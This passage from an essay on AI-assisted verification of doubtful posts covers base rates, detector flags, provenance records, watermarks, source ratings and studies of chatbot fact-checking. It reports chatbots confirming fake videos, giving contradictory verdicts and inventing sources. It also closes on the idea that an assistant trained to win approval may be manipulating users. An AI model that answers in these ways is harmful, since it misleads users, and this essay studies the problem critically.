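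People may most need a prompt to reflect when a story feels right to them. Petrova (2026), in *How partisan loyalty affects our ability to spot false claims*, describes two experiments by Diane Jackson and Jennifer Hoewe in which people chose a liberal or conservative news outlet and then read an article that fitted its politics or clashed with them. All the articles contained false claims. Strong partisans tended to accept the articles that fitted and doubt the ones that clashed. The evidence that they thought harder about the clashing articles is thin, because the researchers measured effort partly by asking whether the story was surprising. And because the experiments included no accurate articles for comparison, partisans who just disliked being surprised would have seemed good at spotting false claims. Still, a Marsh supporter is unlikely to question the riot video unprompted, whereas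 most of Dale's supporters will. An assistant can ask everybody the question about the other side, so it doesn't need to know anyone's politics.

The best time to prompt reflection is before the user has posted the video or defended it to others. Anyone who consults an assistant is already thinking about accuracy, so the question has to be about the video itself. It should also be one the user can answer at least as well as the assistant. If the assistant has already traced the footage to a football match from three years ago, it should show the user the match instead of asking them to guess from details such as the policemen's sleeves.

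## Supplying priors

An assistant can't supply facts a user lacks just by asking her questions, but it can state those facts and still leave the judgement to her. If she sends it the riot video, it could tell her that old football footage often circulates under political captions in election weeks and that the account behind the post is nine days old. It could add that neither the local newspaper nor the police have mentioned a riot, and that the file contains no filming date. It would not call the caption false.

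Only some of this information helps her set a prior. Before she looks at the item, she can estimate how likely it is to be true from how often such posts prove false and how honest the account has been. The newspaper's silence and the data in the file are evidence about this event and this recording. Keeping the two kinds of information separate stops her from counting a fact twice, for instance by setting a lower prior because the account is new and then doubting the post again for the same reason.

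### What a detector's flag means

The results of AI-detection software are easy to misread without the base rate, the share of fakes among the items it checks. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of authentic items. If fakes are rare among the items checked, the chance that a flagged item is fake can be well below 90%.

If 2% of items are fake, 1,000 items include 20 fakes and 980 authentic ones. The detector flags 18 of the fakes and 49 of the authentic items, so 18 of the 67 flagged items, or 27%, are fake. If half the items are fake, the detector flags 450 fakes and 25 authentic items, so a flagged item is about 95% likely to be fake.

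| Share of items that are fake | Chance that a flagged item is fake | Chance that an unflagged item is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 82% | 3% |
| 50% | 95% | 10% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. Its flag always has a likelihood ratio of 18 (90% divided by 5%), so the results differ only because the priors differ. An assistant that reports a detector's score without a base rate therefore misleads people, even if the score is accurate.

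It is harder to say which row applies to the pictures people send to an assistant. *The news we use*, a review of the headlines and articles that psychologists show their participants, cites an estimate that fake news may make up less than 1% of the news people consume. But people send chatbots what they already doubt, and fakes are probably more common among those items. Fact-checkers' monthly counts don't give the rate either, because fact-checkers also choose their cases. A company that runs an assistant could get a better figure by having people investigate a random sample of what its users send. Without that figure, the assistant should give a range.

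People can't easily work out the base rate for themselves. In one experiment the review describes, participants saw either 80% real headlines or 80% fake ones, and were worse at detecting the rarer kind. Someone whose feed is nearly all true may be poorly prepared to spot the occasional fake.

### Signed histories and watermarks

Provenance is the record of where a file came from and what has happened to it since. The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI. As C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) explains, a camera or image generator that supports the standard gives each file it makes a cryptographically signed record of the tool, the time and any use of AI. Editing software can add its own signed entries. If someone tampers with the file or the record, the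 signature no longer matches.

Checking a file gives one of several results. "Valid" means the record is intact, though the signer may be unknown. "Trusted" means the signer is also on C2PA's list. Neither result shows that the scene was what it seemed, since someone could point a trusted camera at a screen playing a deepfake.

A signed history could be more useful for the riot video than any AI detector, because a signed date from three years ago would show that the caption was false. But taking a screenshot or saving the file again in the wrong program can remove that history, and a clip that has passed through several phones in three years has probably lost it.

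A watermark survives more handling because it is part of the content. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, changes an image's pixels or a recording's sound frequencies in ways that software can detect but people can't perceive. It holds much less information than a signed history. Google's public detector can show that someone "made or edited" a file with AI (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*), but not which of the two. A photographer who used AI to sharpen an authentic picture could get the same result as someone who invented the whole scene. C2PA also warns that people can sometimes remove or forge watermarks. A politician's ally could in principle add one to an embarrassing authentic recording to make it look fake.

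A detected watermark is usually strong evidence that AI was used. DeepMind's researchers reported that a version of SynthID for partner companies detected 99.72% of marked images even after the most damaging alterations, and falsely flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*. Suppose that half of all fakes carry such a mark, no authentic items do, and the public tool performs equally well. If 2% of items are fake, an item with a detected watermark is then 91% likely to be fake, compared with 27% for an item flagged by the detector in the table.

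Finding no watermark is much weaker evidence. On the same assumptions, if half of all items are fake, an item without a detected mark has a 33% chance of being fake. According to Rijo, the detector's FAQ explains that the file may come from a model that doesn't use SynthID, or that heavy editing may have damaged the mark. It advises collecting more than one piece of evidence before deciding.

A missing signed history is even weaker evidence of fakery. C2PA recommends treating content without one "cautiously", but nearly all authentic content lacks one, so people who followed this advice today would be cautious about almost everything. Even if 5% of authentic clips carried a signed history and no fakes did, its absence would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 in favour of fakery, which would raise a 20% chance that a clip is fake to just under 21%.

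### How widely companies use them

Constantin reports that Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos with SynthID since 2023 and handles over a million checks a day. In October 2026 the company opened its detector to the public. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents it as a way to identify content from Google's AI and from its partners' tools. At launch those partners were OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company. Meta has a separate checker for its own images, and Reuters found in July that it missed some cropped images.

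C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. By mid-May, only 54 products from 31 companies had passed its tests, though other products support the standard without having taken the tests.

European law is pushing more companies to take part. The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and require clear labels on deepfakes (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Companies must also mark AI output in a machine-readable form, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that someone who receives a picture in a group chat learns nothing from such a mark. An assistant could read the mark for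 them.

These rules still leave gaps. On the day of the December deadline, the French company Mistral announced watermarks and signed metadata for its models' output. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, marking is always on in its own app but off by default for developers who build on its models, some of whom may want to use a different system. People who set out to deceive can choose tools that leave no mark. As more companies mark their output, a growing share of unmarked fakes may be ones meant to pass as real.

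An assistant also has to keep a watermark check separate from its own impression of a picture. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that Gemini looks for a SynthID watermark and then uses "its own reasoning" to add context. These are very different kinds of evidence, and a model's impression can be wrong, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about the Emirati market fire. Users who can't tell whether an answer rests on a watermark or a model's guess can't know how much to trust it.

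### Ratings for news sources

Most doubtful posts come with no provenance data, so the source's record matters more. NewsGuard, a browser extension, puts a green shield beside links to news sites that its reviewers consider reliable and a red one beside those they don't. It doesn't rate individual stories. Kevin Aslett, who also led the study of online searches, said in Popular Science's *The biggest consumers of fake news may benefit* that this lets NewsGuard inform people without telling them something is false.

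Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested the shields in everyday use. In early summer 2020, they offered a randomly chosen group of Americans an incentive to install the extension, and most still had it running weeks later. They surveyed 3,337 people in all and, with permission, tracked the news sites that 968 of them visited.

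The shields did not measurably change which sites people visited or how much they trusted the media. They also did not reduce belief in false stories then circulating about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The survey was large enough to rule out even very small average effects on beliefs.

One reason is that most participants had little to correct. In the weeks before the experiment, more than 65% hadn't visited any unreliable news sites. Among the tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets, the average reliability of the sites they visited rose by 5.4% while the shields were visible and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free version ended. These are the people who most need help, but the evidence that the shields helped them is weak because the group had only about 100 members and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance.

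Making a publisher's name or logo more prominent doesn't seem to do much either. Aslett and colleagues note that earlier studies had failed to show convincingly that such cues protect people from misinformation, perhaps because people know too little about small outlets to judge them by name. Expert ratings provide that missing information, and in some experiments a rating shown next to an invented article did change how true people thought it was. Attention most likely explains the difference. A person in a survey sees one article and one rating, while someone scrolling through search results can ignore a small shield. An assistant's user has just asked about a particular post, so she is closer to the person in the survey, though she also cares more about the answer.

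Partisans may reject the ratings. Andrew Guess, one of the researchers, suggested that labels may be too subtle when people's views of news sources follow their party, according to *Does Presenting Credibility Labels of Journalistic Sources Affect News Consumption*, a press release from CSMaP, the New York University centre that ran the study. Someone who thinks the reviewers are biased has no reason to trust their ratings, even though NewsGuard's didn't simply favour one side at the time. Fox News and CNN both had green shields, and the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the left-wing Daily Kos both had red ones.

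An assistant can partly avoid the problem by giving the record behind a rating. For example, it could say, "This account has posted six videos of street violence since it opened nine days ago, and four were from other countries." A Marsh supporter can check this by opening the videos. She may still suspect the assistant of choosing unflattering examples, so it should list all six.

### Warnings that cost belief in the truth

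The simplest prior an assistant could give is a general warning that the internet is full of fakes. It requires no knowledge of the item, but it is the riskiest option because it can make people doubt everything.

*A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* cites experiments in which people primed to be suspicious of a message's sender got better at detecting false messages but worse at recognising true ones. Similarly, *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* found that media literacy tips made American adults more sceptical of both inaccurate and accurate cancer news. Similar tips promoted by Facebook had improved discernment about political news in several countries, so the effect may depend on the subject. A reader who wrongly dismisses cancer news could also be worse off than one who wrongly dismisses political news.

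*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* reports the same drawback for a wider range of methods, including fact-checks and media literacy tips. To try to reduce blanket doubt, the researchers also designed a lesson that taught people to look for bias in how outlets frame a story instead of hunting for falsehoods. But the interventions they tested, including the new ones, lowered belief in factual information as well as false information.

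Because most news is true, even a small rise in suspicion can do more harm than good. Out of 1,000 posts, 950 of them true, a reader with a neutral threshold and the same discernment as the Marsh supporter (a d′ of 1.10) believes about 673 true posts and 15 false ones. If a warning makes her threshold slightly stricter (c = 0.2), she believes about 605 true posts and 11 false ones, so she avoids three or four fakes but also rejects 68 more true stories. The same shift would look much more reasonable in an experiment where half the items are false.

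Pfänder and Altay argue that if people doubt true news more than they fall for false news, interventions should focus on raising trust in reliable information. Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) tested this approach with 3,919 Americans. Some participants read the usual tips for spotting false news, some read tips for recognising reliable news, and others read a mixture. All three sets improved discernment in what people believed and what they would share. The tips about reliable news also raised trust in traditional media.

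The researchers also varied how much of the news was true, and the mixed tips worked best when 75% of it was, the most realistic proportion they tried. The experiment shows that people can learn to judge news better without learning to distrust it. But the effects of the three sets were more alike than different, so it doesn't show that tips about reliable news are much better than warnings. In Eastmere, an assistant could tell a doubtful Dale supporter that the fire service publishes its call-outs and that Monday night's list includes Marsh's office. That would give him a reason to believe the claim about the fire, even if he rightly doubts the picture.

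### Choosing what to compare it with

Every base rate depends on a reference class, the group of past cases with which someone compares the new one. The riot post belongs to many such groups, including videos in a local news feed, videos of unrest from an election week, and videos of unrest from brand-new accounts. Each group has its own rate of false captions, and none is the only correct comparison.

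The choice can matter a lot. Suppose the rates are those in the table below, and local outlets report 95% of real riots by lunchtime the next day. Finding no such report is then about 20 times as likely if there was no riot as if there was one.

| Reference class | Captions that prove false | Chance this caption is false, given no local report |
|---|---|---|
| Videos in local news feeds | 2% | 29% |
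| Videos of unrest in election weeks | 25% | 87% |
| Videos of unrest from new accounts in election weeks | 60% | 97% |

These rates are invented, but they illustrate a real difficulty. An assistant could make the caption look probably true or almost certainly false just by choosing which row to use. Narrower groups resemble the post more closely but contain fewer past cases, so the 60% might come from three false captions out of five.

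The assistant should therefore show rates for two or three reference classes and say how many cases each rate is based on and what it measures. For example, nearly all shaky phone footage of crowds may be authentic, but much of it may circulate with false captions. A user who is told only that such footage "is rarely AI-generated" could reasonably but wrongly believe a caption that says the crowd was rioting.

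Offering several numbers also has a drawback, because a Marsh supporter who wants the riot to be real can pick the 2% and ignore the rest, as Kunda's account would predict. The assistant can't prevent this, but it can make it harder by using the same reference classes for posts about either candidate.

Giving the evidence separately from the prior helps more, because people can then apply it to their own prior. Suppose the Marsh supporter rejects all three rows and thinks there is an 80% chance that the caption is true. If she accepts that a real riot would almost certainly have made the local news, the lack of coverage should still bring her down to 17%, without her having to accept anyone else's opinion of Dale's supporters. Stronger evidence makes the choice of row matter even less. If the assistant finds the same footage in a three-year-old report of a football match, all three rows lead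 to the same answer.

A lack of news coverage isn't always this informative. It means little ten minutes after an event, in a town with no newspaper, or when a recording shows a private conversation that no reporter could have heard. Reports also count for less when they aren't independent, so five websites that all cite the same post count as one source.

### When the unlikely thing happened

Priors can lead people to dismiss a rare event that is real. In Barari and colleagues' study, four out of five Democrats rejected an authentic clip of Obama, and more might have done so if an assistant had told them how rarely presidents make such remarks. Campaign offices hardly ever burn down, but an assistant that said so to someone asking about the fire in Eastmere would push her towards the wrong answer.

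The mistake there is to consider only how rare fires are, and not how rare they are compared with false reports of fires. Suppose that in a given week one campaign office in 10,000 burns down, which people always report, and that somebody invents a fire at one in 100,000. True reports then outnumber false ones by ten to one, so a report of a fire is about 91% likely to be true. If image generators made invented fires ten times as common, the odds would be even. Fakes that are easy to make can therefore make true reports of rare events less believable, even if the events happen as often as before.

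An assistant should therefore tell the user how often reports of this kind turn out to be true, and what would change the estimate. For the office fire, an entry in the fire service's log would outweigh any prior based on how rarely offices burn. In the first hour, before that entry exists, the assistant may have to say that the report is uncertain and that the user can check again later.

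## Giving a verdict: how often it is right and what it does to belief

Someone who sends an assistant the riot video usually wants to know whether it's real. On X, anyone can tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, under a post and ask "is this true?", and Grok typically replies publicly within seconds. Perplexity, an AI search company, runs a similar account there. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted the requests to both bots in *@Grok Is This True?*. Their latest figure, as reported by Wack and Warren (2026) in *Fact-check?*, is 1,555,275 requests in English between February and September 2025.

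Checking posts is a common use of Grok but not the main one. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, classified 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that 17.8% were requests to verify something. About three-quarters of the users appeared only once, but the researchers had only a sample of Grok's replies, so some of those users had probably asked more often. Few people besides the person asking saw the typical answer.

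Many people who ask for a fact-check seem to be doubting something accurate. In Wack and Warren's sample of requests from January and February 2026, Grok called 19,042 posts either true or false, and 51.4% of them true. Those verdicts may be wrong, but in a smaller sample a Perplexity model agreed with about four-fifths of the ones it could resolve. Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections, can't reassure people who doubt an accurate post, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading.

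Almost 90% of the answered requests were about whether a claim was true, and only 5% were about whether an image or video was authentic. A chatbot's overall accuracy on X is therefore a poor measure of how well it judges images and videos.

### How often the verdict is right

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. Wack and Warren report that, in the latest version of the paper, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With so few posts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

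If the fact-checkers' mistakes were independent, even a judge who was always right would have agreed with them at most about 77% of the time, because they were sometimes wrong, so the 57.9% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. On posts that experts found hard to rate, Grok-3 did about as well as a fourth fact-checker might have. But agreement rates don't show how serious the disagreements were, and a bot that confuses "true" with "mostly true" does less harm than one that confuses "true" with "false".

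Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a harder test, led by Matthew DeVerna. His team gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had checked over 18 years. The models had to predict which of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", each claim had received. Their scores were measured in macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating equal weight. Random guessing would score about 0.17 at best, and models answering from memory scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3.

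Letting the models reason at length raised scores by only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models often failed to find anything useful. Giving the models relevant summaries from a curated database helped much more, raising the best score from 0.27 to 0.90.

Those summaries were of PolitiFact's own articles, so the models could often read the answer they were supposed to predict. The experiment therefore shows that a chatbot can apply an existing fact-check, which is useful because old rumours keep coming back, but not that it can investigate a new claim. The low scores also understate the models' accuracy, because a model got no credit for answering "Half True" when PolitiFact had said "Mostly True".

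Chatbots did better in a more recent test of the versions ordinary people use. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to write two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access.

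The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots also left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google objected that the questions didn't represent normal use, and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links.

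All 15 stories in NPR's test were false, so a chatbot that called every story false would have got a perfect score. The test can't measure how often a chatbot rejects a true story, which matters because half of what people ask Grok about may be true.

Other results look less encouraging, partly because they don't measure only whether the verdict is right. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error, though an answer can get a date wrong and still reach the right conclusion. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions,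 but some were out of date or changed from one day to the next.

### Pictures of real events

Chatbots' recorded failures with images and footage are more striking. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examines Grok's replies about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, which was viewed over 6.8 million times in June 2025. People tagged Grok under the video 353 times, and Grok answered 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31% of Grok's answers wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport.

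Sometimes Grok confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. It placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran in some answers, and cited text that wasn't in the video. A user who asked once couldn't have known that the next person got the opposite answer. Asking again can reveal that a verdict is unreliable, though a chatbot can also repeat the same mistake every time.

Another fake video showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv after an Iranian strike. Grok called it real several times and cited accurate reports from CBS News, CNN and others that Iran had struck the city. The reports were evidence that strikes had happened, but not that this video showed one. An assistant could make the same mistake with the picture of the fire in Eastmere. It may find the fire service's record of Monday's call-out and conclude that the picture is authentic, when the record supports only the caption.

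Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of its chatbot trial, which covered Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4. Its list has 33 entries from before Full Fact published its own articles. In 14 of them, at least one chatbot accepted an AI-generated, edited or otherwise fake picture or video as real. In another ten, a chatbot got the place, date or event wrong. For example, two Gemini models wrongly said that a video of objects being thrown at police vehicles showed Belfast after a knife attack. An assistant could make a very similar mistake about the riot video. A chatbot called genuine footage AI-generated in only one entry, the Emirati market fire.

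Full Fact asks mostly about content it already has reason to doubt, so its results don't show that chatbots generally lean towards accepting fakes. It also didn't publish how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel and sent links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. If a model couldn't open the link, its answer may have been a guess based on the words around the picture. Google said that when it retested the same claims on its consumer website, the site "consistently debunked" them.

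Companies have since released newer models, and NPR didn't record which versions it tested. The failures above show the kinds of mistake to check for, but not how often a current model makes them.

### Borrowing the answer

Chatbots often do better once a person has done the checking. When the Community Note appeared under the airport video, Grok began citing it within about a minute and used it 67 times to label the video inauthentic, though it still sometimes called the footage real. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that during the 2026 Middle East conflict, Grok missed some manipulated material but answered correctly in other cases and cited fact-checkers, including the Persian-language service Factnameh.

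Full Fact saw the same thing when it repeated its questions after publication. Every chatbot that had accepted a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window as genuine corrected itself. But two Gemini models still labelled an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation it had attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrote that he was not the mayor.

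Verdicts are therefore likely to be least reliable in the first hours, when people most want them and nobody has checked anything. A chatbot that searches the web then faces the same data voids as a person. Morgan Wack told NPR that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

Chatbots may also be leading people to contribute fewer corrections. Indicator, a news site, describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected how Community Notes would have developed without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, people wrote, rated and requested fewer notes than projected. Something else could have changed on X at the same time, so this doesn't prove that Grok caused the difference.

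AI systems now write some of the notes. Indicator estimates that they wrote about 18% of the notes that raters found helpful in early January 2026, up from 11% in December. A chatbot that cites a note may therefore be repeating another AI's work, which isn't necessarily bad if the other system found good evidence. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of AI-written notes, used a model instructed to check whether a post is a joke, search for sources on both sides, and return nothing if it can't find enough evidence.

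### How far a verdict moves people

Chatbots' fact-checks change what people believe. In Renault and colleagues' survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a verdict when they knew it came from Grok, though not when it came from Perplexity.

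This could be motivated reasoning, if people use Grok's name as an excuse to reject an unwelcome answer. It could also be honest distrust, since Elon Musk's politics give people a reason to expect his company's chatbot to be politically biased. The experiment doesn't separate the two. Outside the experiment, people who asked Grok for fact-checks were more likely to be Republicans, and people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. If each side consults only the assistant it trusts, a verdict from either assistant will do little to settle arguments between the two sides, and fact-checkers built with a political slant would make that worse.

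Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, measured the effect of a verdict more closely. Their 304 American participants rated how likely factual claims were to be true, read an AI answer, and rated them again. The AI was always right, though nobody told the participants this. They took the correct side on 63.3% of claims before reading the answer and 80.0% after.

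People were wrong about one claim in five even after reading a correct answer. Some misunderstood the answer because the AI had answered a related question instead of saying "true" or "false". For a claim about the 2016 Olympics, it named the host city and left participants to compare that with the claim. The 80% accuracy rate may be slightly too high, since the researchers excluded ten people who got fewer than half the factual claims right.

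The study can't show directly what a wrong verdict would have done, but a simple model gives an idea. Suppose a person is right a share *u* of the time without help, the assistant is right a share *p* of the time, and the person switches to the assistant's answer in a share *f* of their disagreements. If the two make unrelated mistakes, then:

accuracy after the verdict = u + f × (p − u)

In Wu and colleagues' study, *u* was 63.3% and *p* was 100%. The rise was 16.7 points out of a possible 36.7, so *f* was about 0.45. The table shows what would happen to the same people with less accurate assistants.

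| Assistant is right | Person's accuracy after the verdict |
|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 62% |
| 75% of the time | 69% |
| 90% of the time | 75% |
| Always | 80% |

On average, a verdict helps only if the assistant is right more often than the person asking. It usually will be when a stranger to Eastmere asks about the local fire service, but it may not be when the person asking is a resident who can see from her window that the square in the riot video isn't the one in her town.

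The model assumes that people follow wrong answers as readily as right ones, and there is some reason to think they might. Wu and colleagues also had participants rate opinions, with the AI supporting or opposing each participant's view at random. Agreement with the AI still rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. Wu and colleagues cite research in which deceptive AI explanations persuaded people more than accurate ones did.

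If people could tell good verdicts from bad ones, they would do better than the table suggests. To tell them apart, people need to see the evidence, and Grok often doesn't show it. In Wack and Warren's sample, 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked a source, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

An assistant's wording also affects how much it changes beliefs. Wu and colleagues varied the detail and tone of answers, and found that those with more facts, figures and citations, in a neutral tone, changed beliefs most. Adding phrases such as "undoubtedly" made people less likely to change sides, though it could still change how sure they were of their side. Detail can also make a mistaken answer more persuasive. ChatGPT wrongly told Full Fact that footage of a fire in Glasgow matched a clip of a fire in Tel Aviv, and gave the date, the street and the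 outlet that had supposedly posted it first.

### When the assistant is wrong or unsure

An earlier experiment did include wrong and uncertain verdicts. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed political headlines to Americans, along with fact-checks from an early version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it was often unsure about the true ones and called some of them false. Overall, its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did.

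The chatbot did some harm that the average doesn't show. People believed true headlines less when the chatbot had wrongly called them false. They also believed false headlines more when the chatbot said it was unsure, perhaps because they expect a fact-checker to catch falsehoods and so hear "I'm not sure" as "I found nothing wrong". Current chatbots are much better than that one, so the overall result is now mostly of historical interest. But people may still react to uncertainty this way, because the reaction depends on the reader as well as the model.

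NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* reports that leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions about false news claims in August 2024 and none in August 2025, after companies had added web search. Over the same year, the share of answers that repeated a false claim nearly doubled, to 35%. Some harmless refusals had become false answers. NPR later got a better result, but its test used different questions, so it doesn't show how much chatbots have changed since.

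Many uncertain answers fall between a refusal and a verdict. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation, so someone who read only the first few lines would have taken the story as true.

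If an assistant can't tell whether the riot video shows Eastmere, it should say so in its first sentence and explain what it checked. "I found no local report of a riot, but I couldn't trace the footage" is harder to mistake for approval than "I'm not sure", and it gives the user something to follow up.

### What readers make of an "AI-generated" label

An "AI-generated" label is a verdict only on where a picture came from, but readers seem to treat it partly as a verdict on whether the claim attached to the picture is true.

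Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested "AI-generated" labels on headlines in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*. In two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, labeling a headline this way lowered people's ratings of its accuracy and their willingness to share it. This happened whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it.

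People didn't treat "AI-generated" as a synonym for "false", since a "false" label had about three times the effect. They seem to have assumed that "AI-generated" meant an AI had written the whole article without human supervision, which would be a fair reason for some doubt. But the label would have raised just as much doubt about an article whose journalist had used AI only to shorten the headline.

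In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans posts with misleading AI-generated images. They compared labels that described how an image was made with labels that warned it could mislead. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, but labels that mentioned only AI did little to change whether people said they would engage with the post.

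Less belief was the right result in that case, because the posts were misleading. But a correct "AI-generated" label on the picture of the Eastmere fire could make readers doubt that the fire happened. Adding a second sentence to the label would prevent much of that doubt: "This picture is AI-generated. The fire service confirms that there was a fire."

The riot video has the opposite problem, because a truthful system would give it no AI label. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made people believe the unlabelled ones more. If readers get used to labels on AI content, they may take a missing label as a sign that the footage is authentic, and then believe the caption. Provenance data can't correct that mistake unless it includes where and when the clip was filmed.

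### After the assistant has gone

Even correct verdicts could do harm if people stop practising their own judgement. Rani and colleagues looked for this in their four-week study. At weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged four news items, two real and two fabricated, before and after discussing them with the chatbot, and then judged new items alone.

The chatbot, GPT-4o with Google search, usually persuaded people of the right answer. People who started out wrong changed their answer in 81% of conversations, and those who started out right almost never did. Accuracy on the discussed items rose by an average of 21 percentage points.

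By contrast, performance on the new items declined. At week 4, participants' accuracy just after using the chatbot was 15.3 points lower than at the same stage of the first session. Nearly all of the decline was on fabricated items. Participants had become worse at telling real items from fabricated ones. If they had only become more willing to call items real, their accuracy on real items would have risen, but it barely changed.

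Rani and colleagues suggest that people had come to depend on the chatbot. The share of participants' messages agreeing with it rose from 20.9% to 28.5%. By the last session, one participant described being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories. Participants' written comments are weaker evidence than they look, though, because the researchers quote this same person as an example of both growing dependence and growing scepticism.

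A larger weakness of the accuracy results is that everyone in the study used the chatbot. Without a comparison group that judged pictures for four weeks with no AI, we can't tell how much of the decline came from the chatbot and how much from boredom or fatigue. Tiredness within a session can't explain the decline alone, since participants were also tired at the end of the first session, but they may have put in less effort each time. The study used only 49 items, so the last session could also have had harder fakes by chance, which would have contributed to the decline. Of the 105 people who signed up, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another ten for failing attention checks.

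The decline may also have been temporary. At the start of the last session, before using the chatbot, participants were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first, but this could have been chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so a lasting loss is also possible. There is no sign that a month of correct answers taught people to do better by themselves. Rani and colleagues mention a similar finding in medicine, where doctors who had used AI to detect cancer became worse at detecting it without the tool.

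The chatbot was also never wrong about the items participants judged, because the researchers had started with 55 items and removed the six that their system misclassified. Relying on it was therefore sensible within the study. People might stay more alert with an assistant that sometimes made visible mistakes, but they might also accept its wrong verdicts.

Even a temporary loss could matter, because people judge most of what they see without asking anyone. A Marsh supporter might ask the assistant about the riot video, learn that it is fake, and then scroll past 50 other posts. If asking makes her less watchful for the next few minutes, she could believe another fake among those posts.

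## When help becomes persuasion

An assistant that gets a Marsh supporter to stop believing the riot video may have informed, persuaded or manipulated her. Her survey answers could be the same in all three cases, because the difference lies in how the assistant changed her mind.

Informing someone means giving her facts that bear on her question, whichever answer they favour, while persuading her means trying to get her to accept a particular answer. Persuasion is rational if it works by giving her reasons that the persuader thinks are good. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with both rational persuasion and coercion, but they disagree about how to define it (*The Ethics of Manipulation*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026).

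Some philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example because it is hidden. Patients may be more willing to have an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die, and few would notice that the wording had influenced them. But this definition leaves out a teenager's open nagging for a new phone, which seems manipulative too. Others define manipulation as trickery. Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good". That doesn't cover nagging either, so a third group defines manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, but this leaves out trickery. Several philosophers conclude that manipulation can be either trickery or pressure, and a few doubt that any definition could cover every case.

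Many of these accounts assume a manipulator with intentions, and it is unclear whether a chatbot has any. Michael Klenk's account avoids this problem. He thinks someone who influences people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons is manipulating them. A company that trained an assistant to win users' approval, and never checked how the assistant won it, might fit that description even if nobody there meant to mislead anyone.

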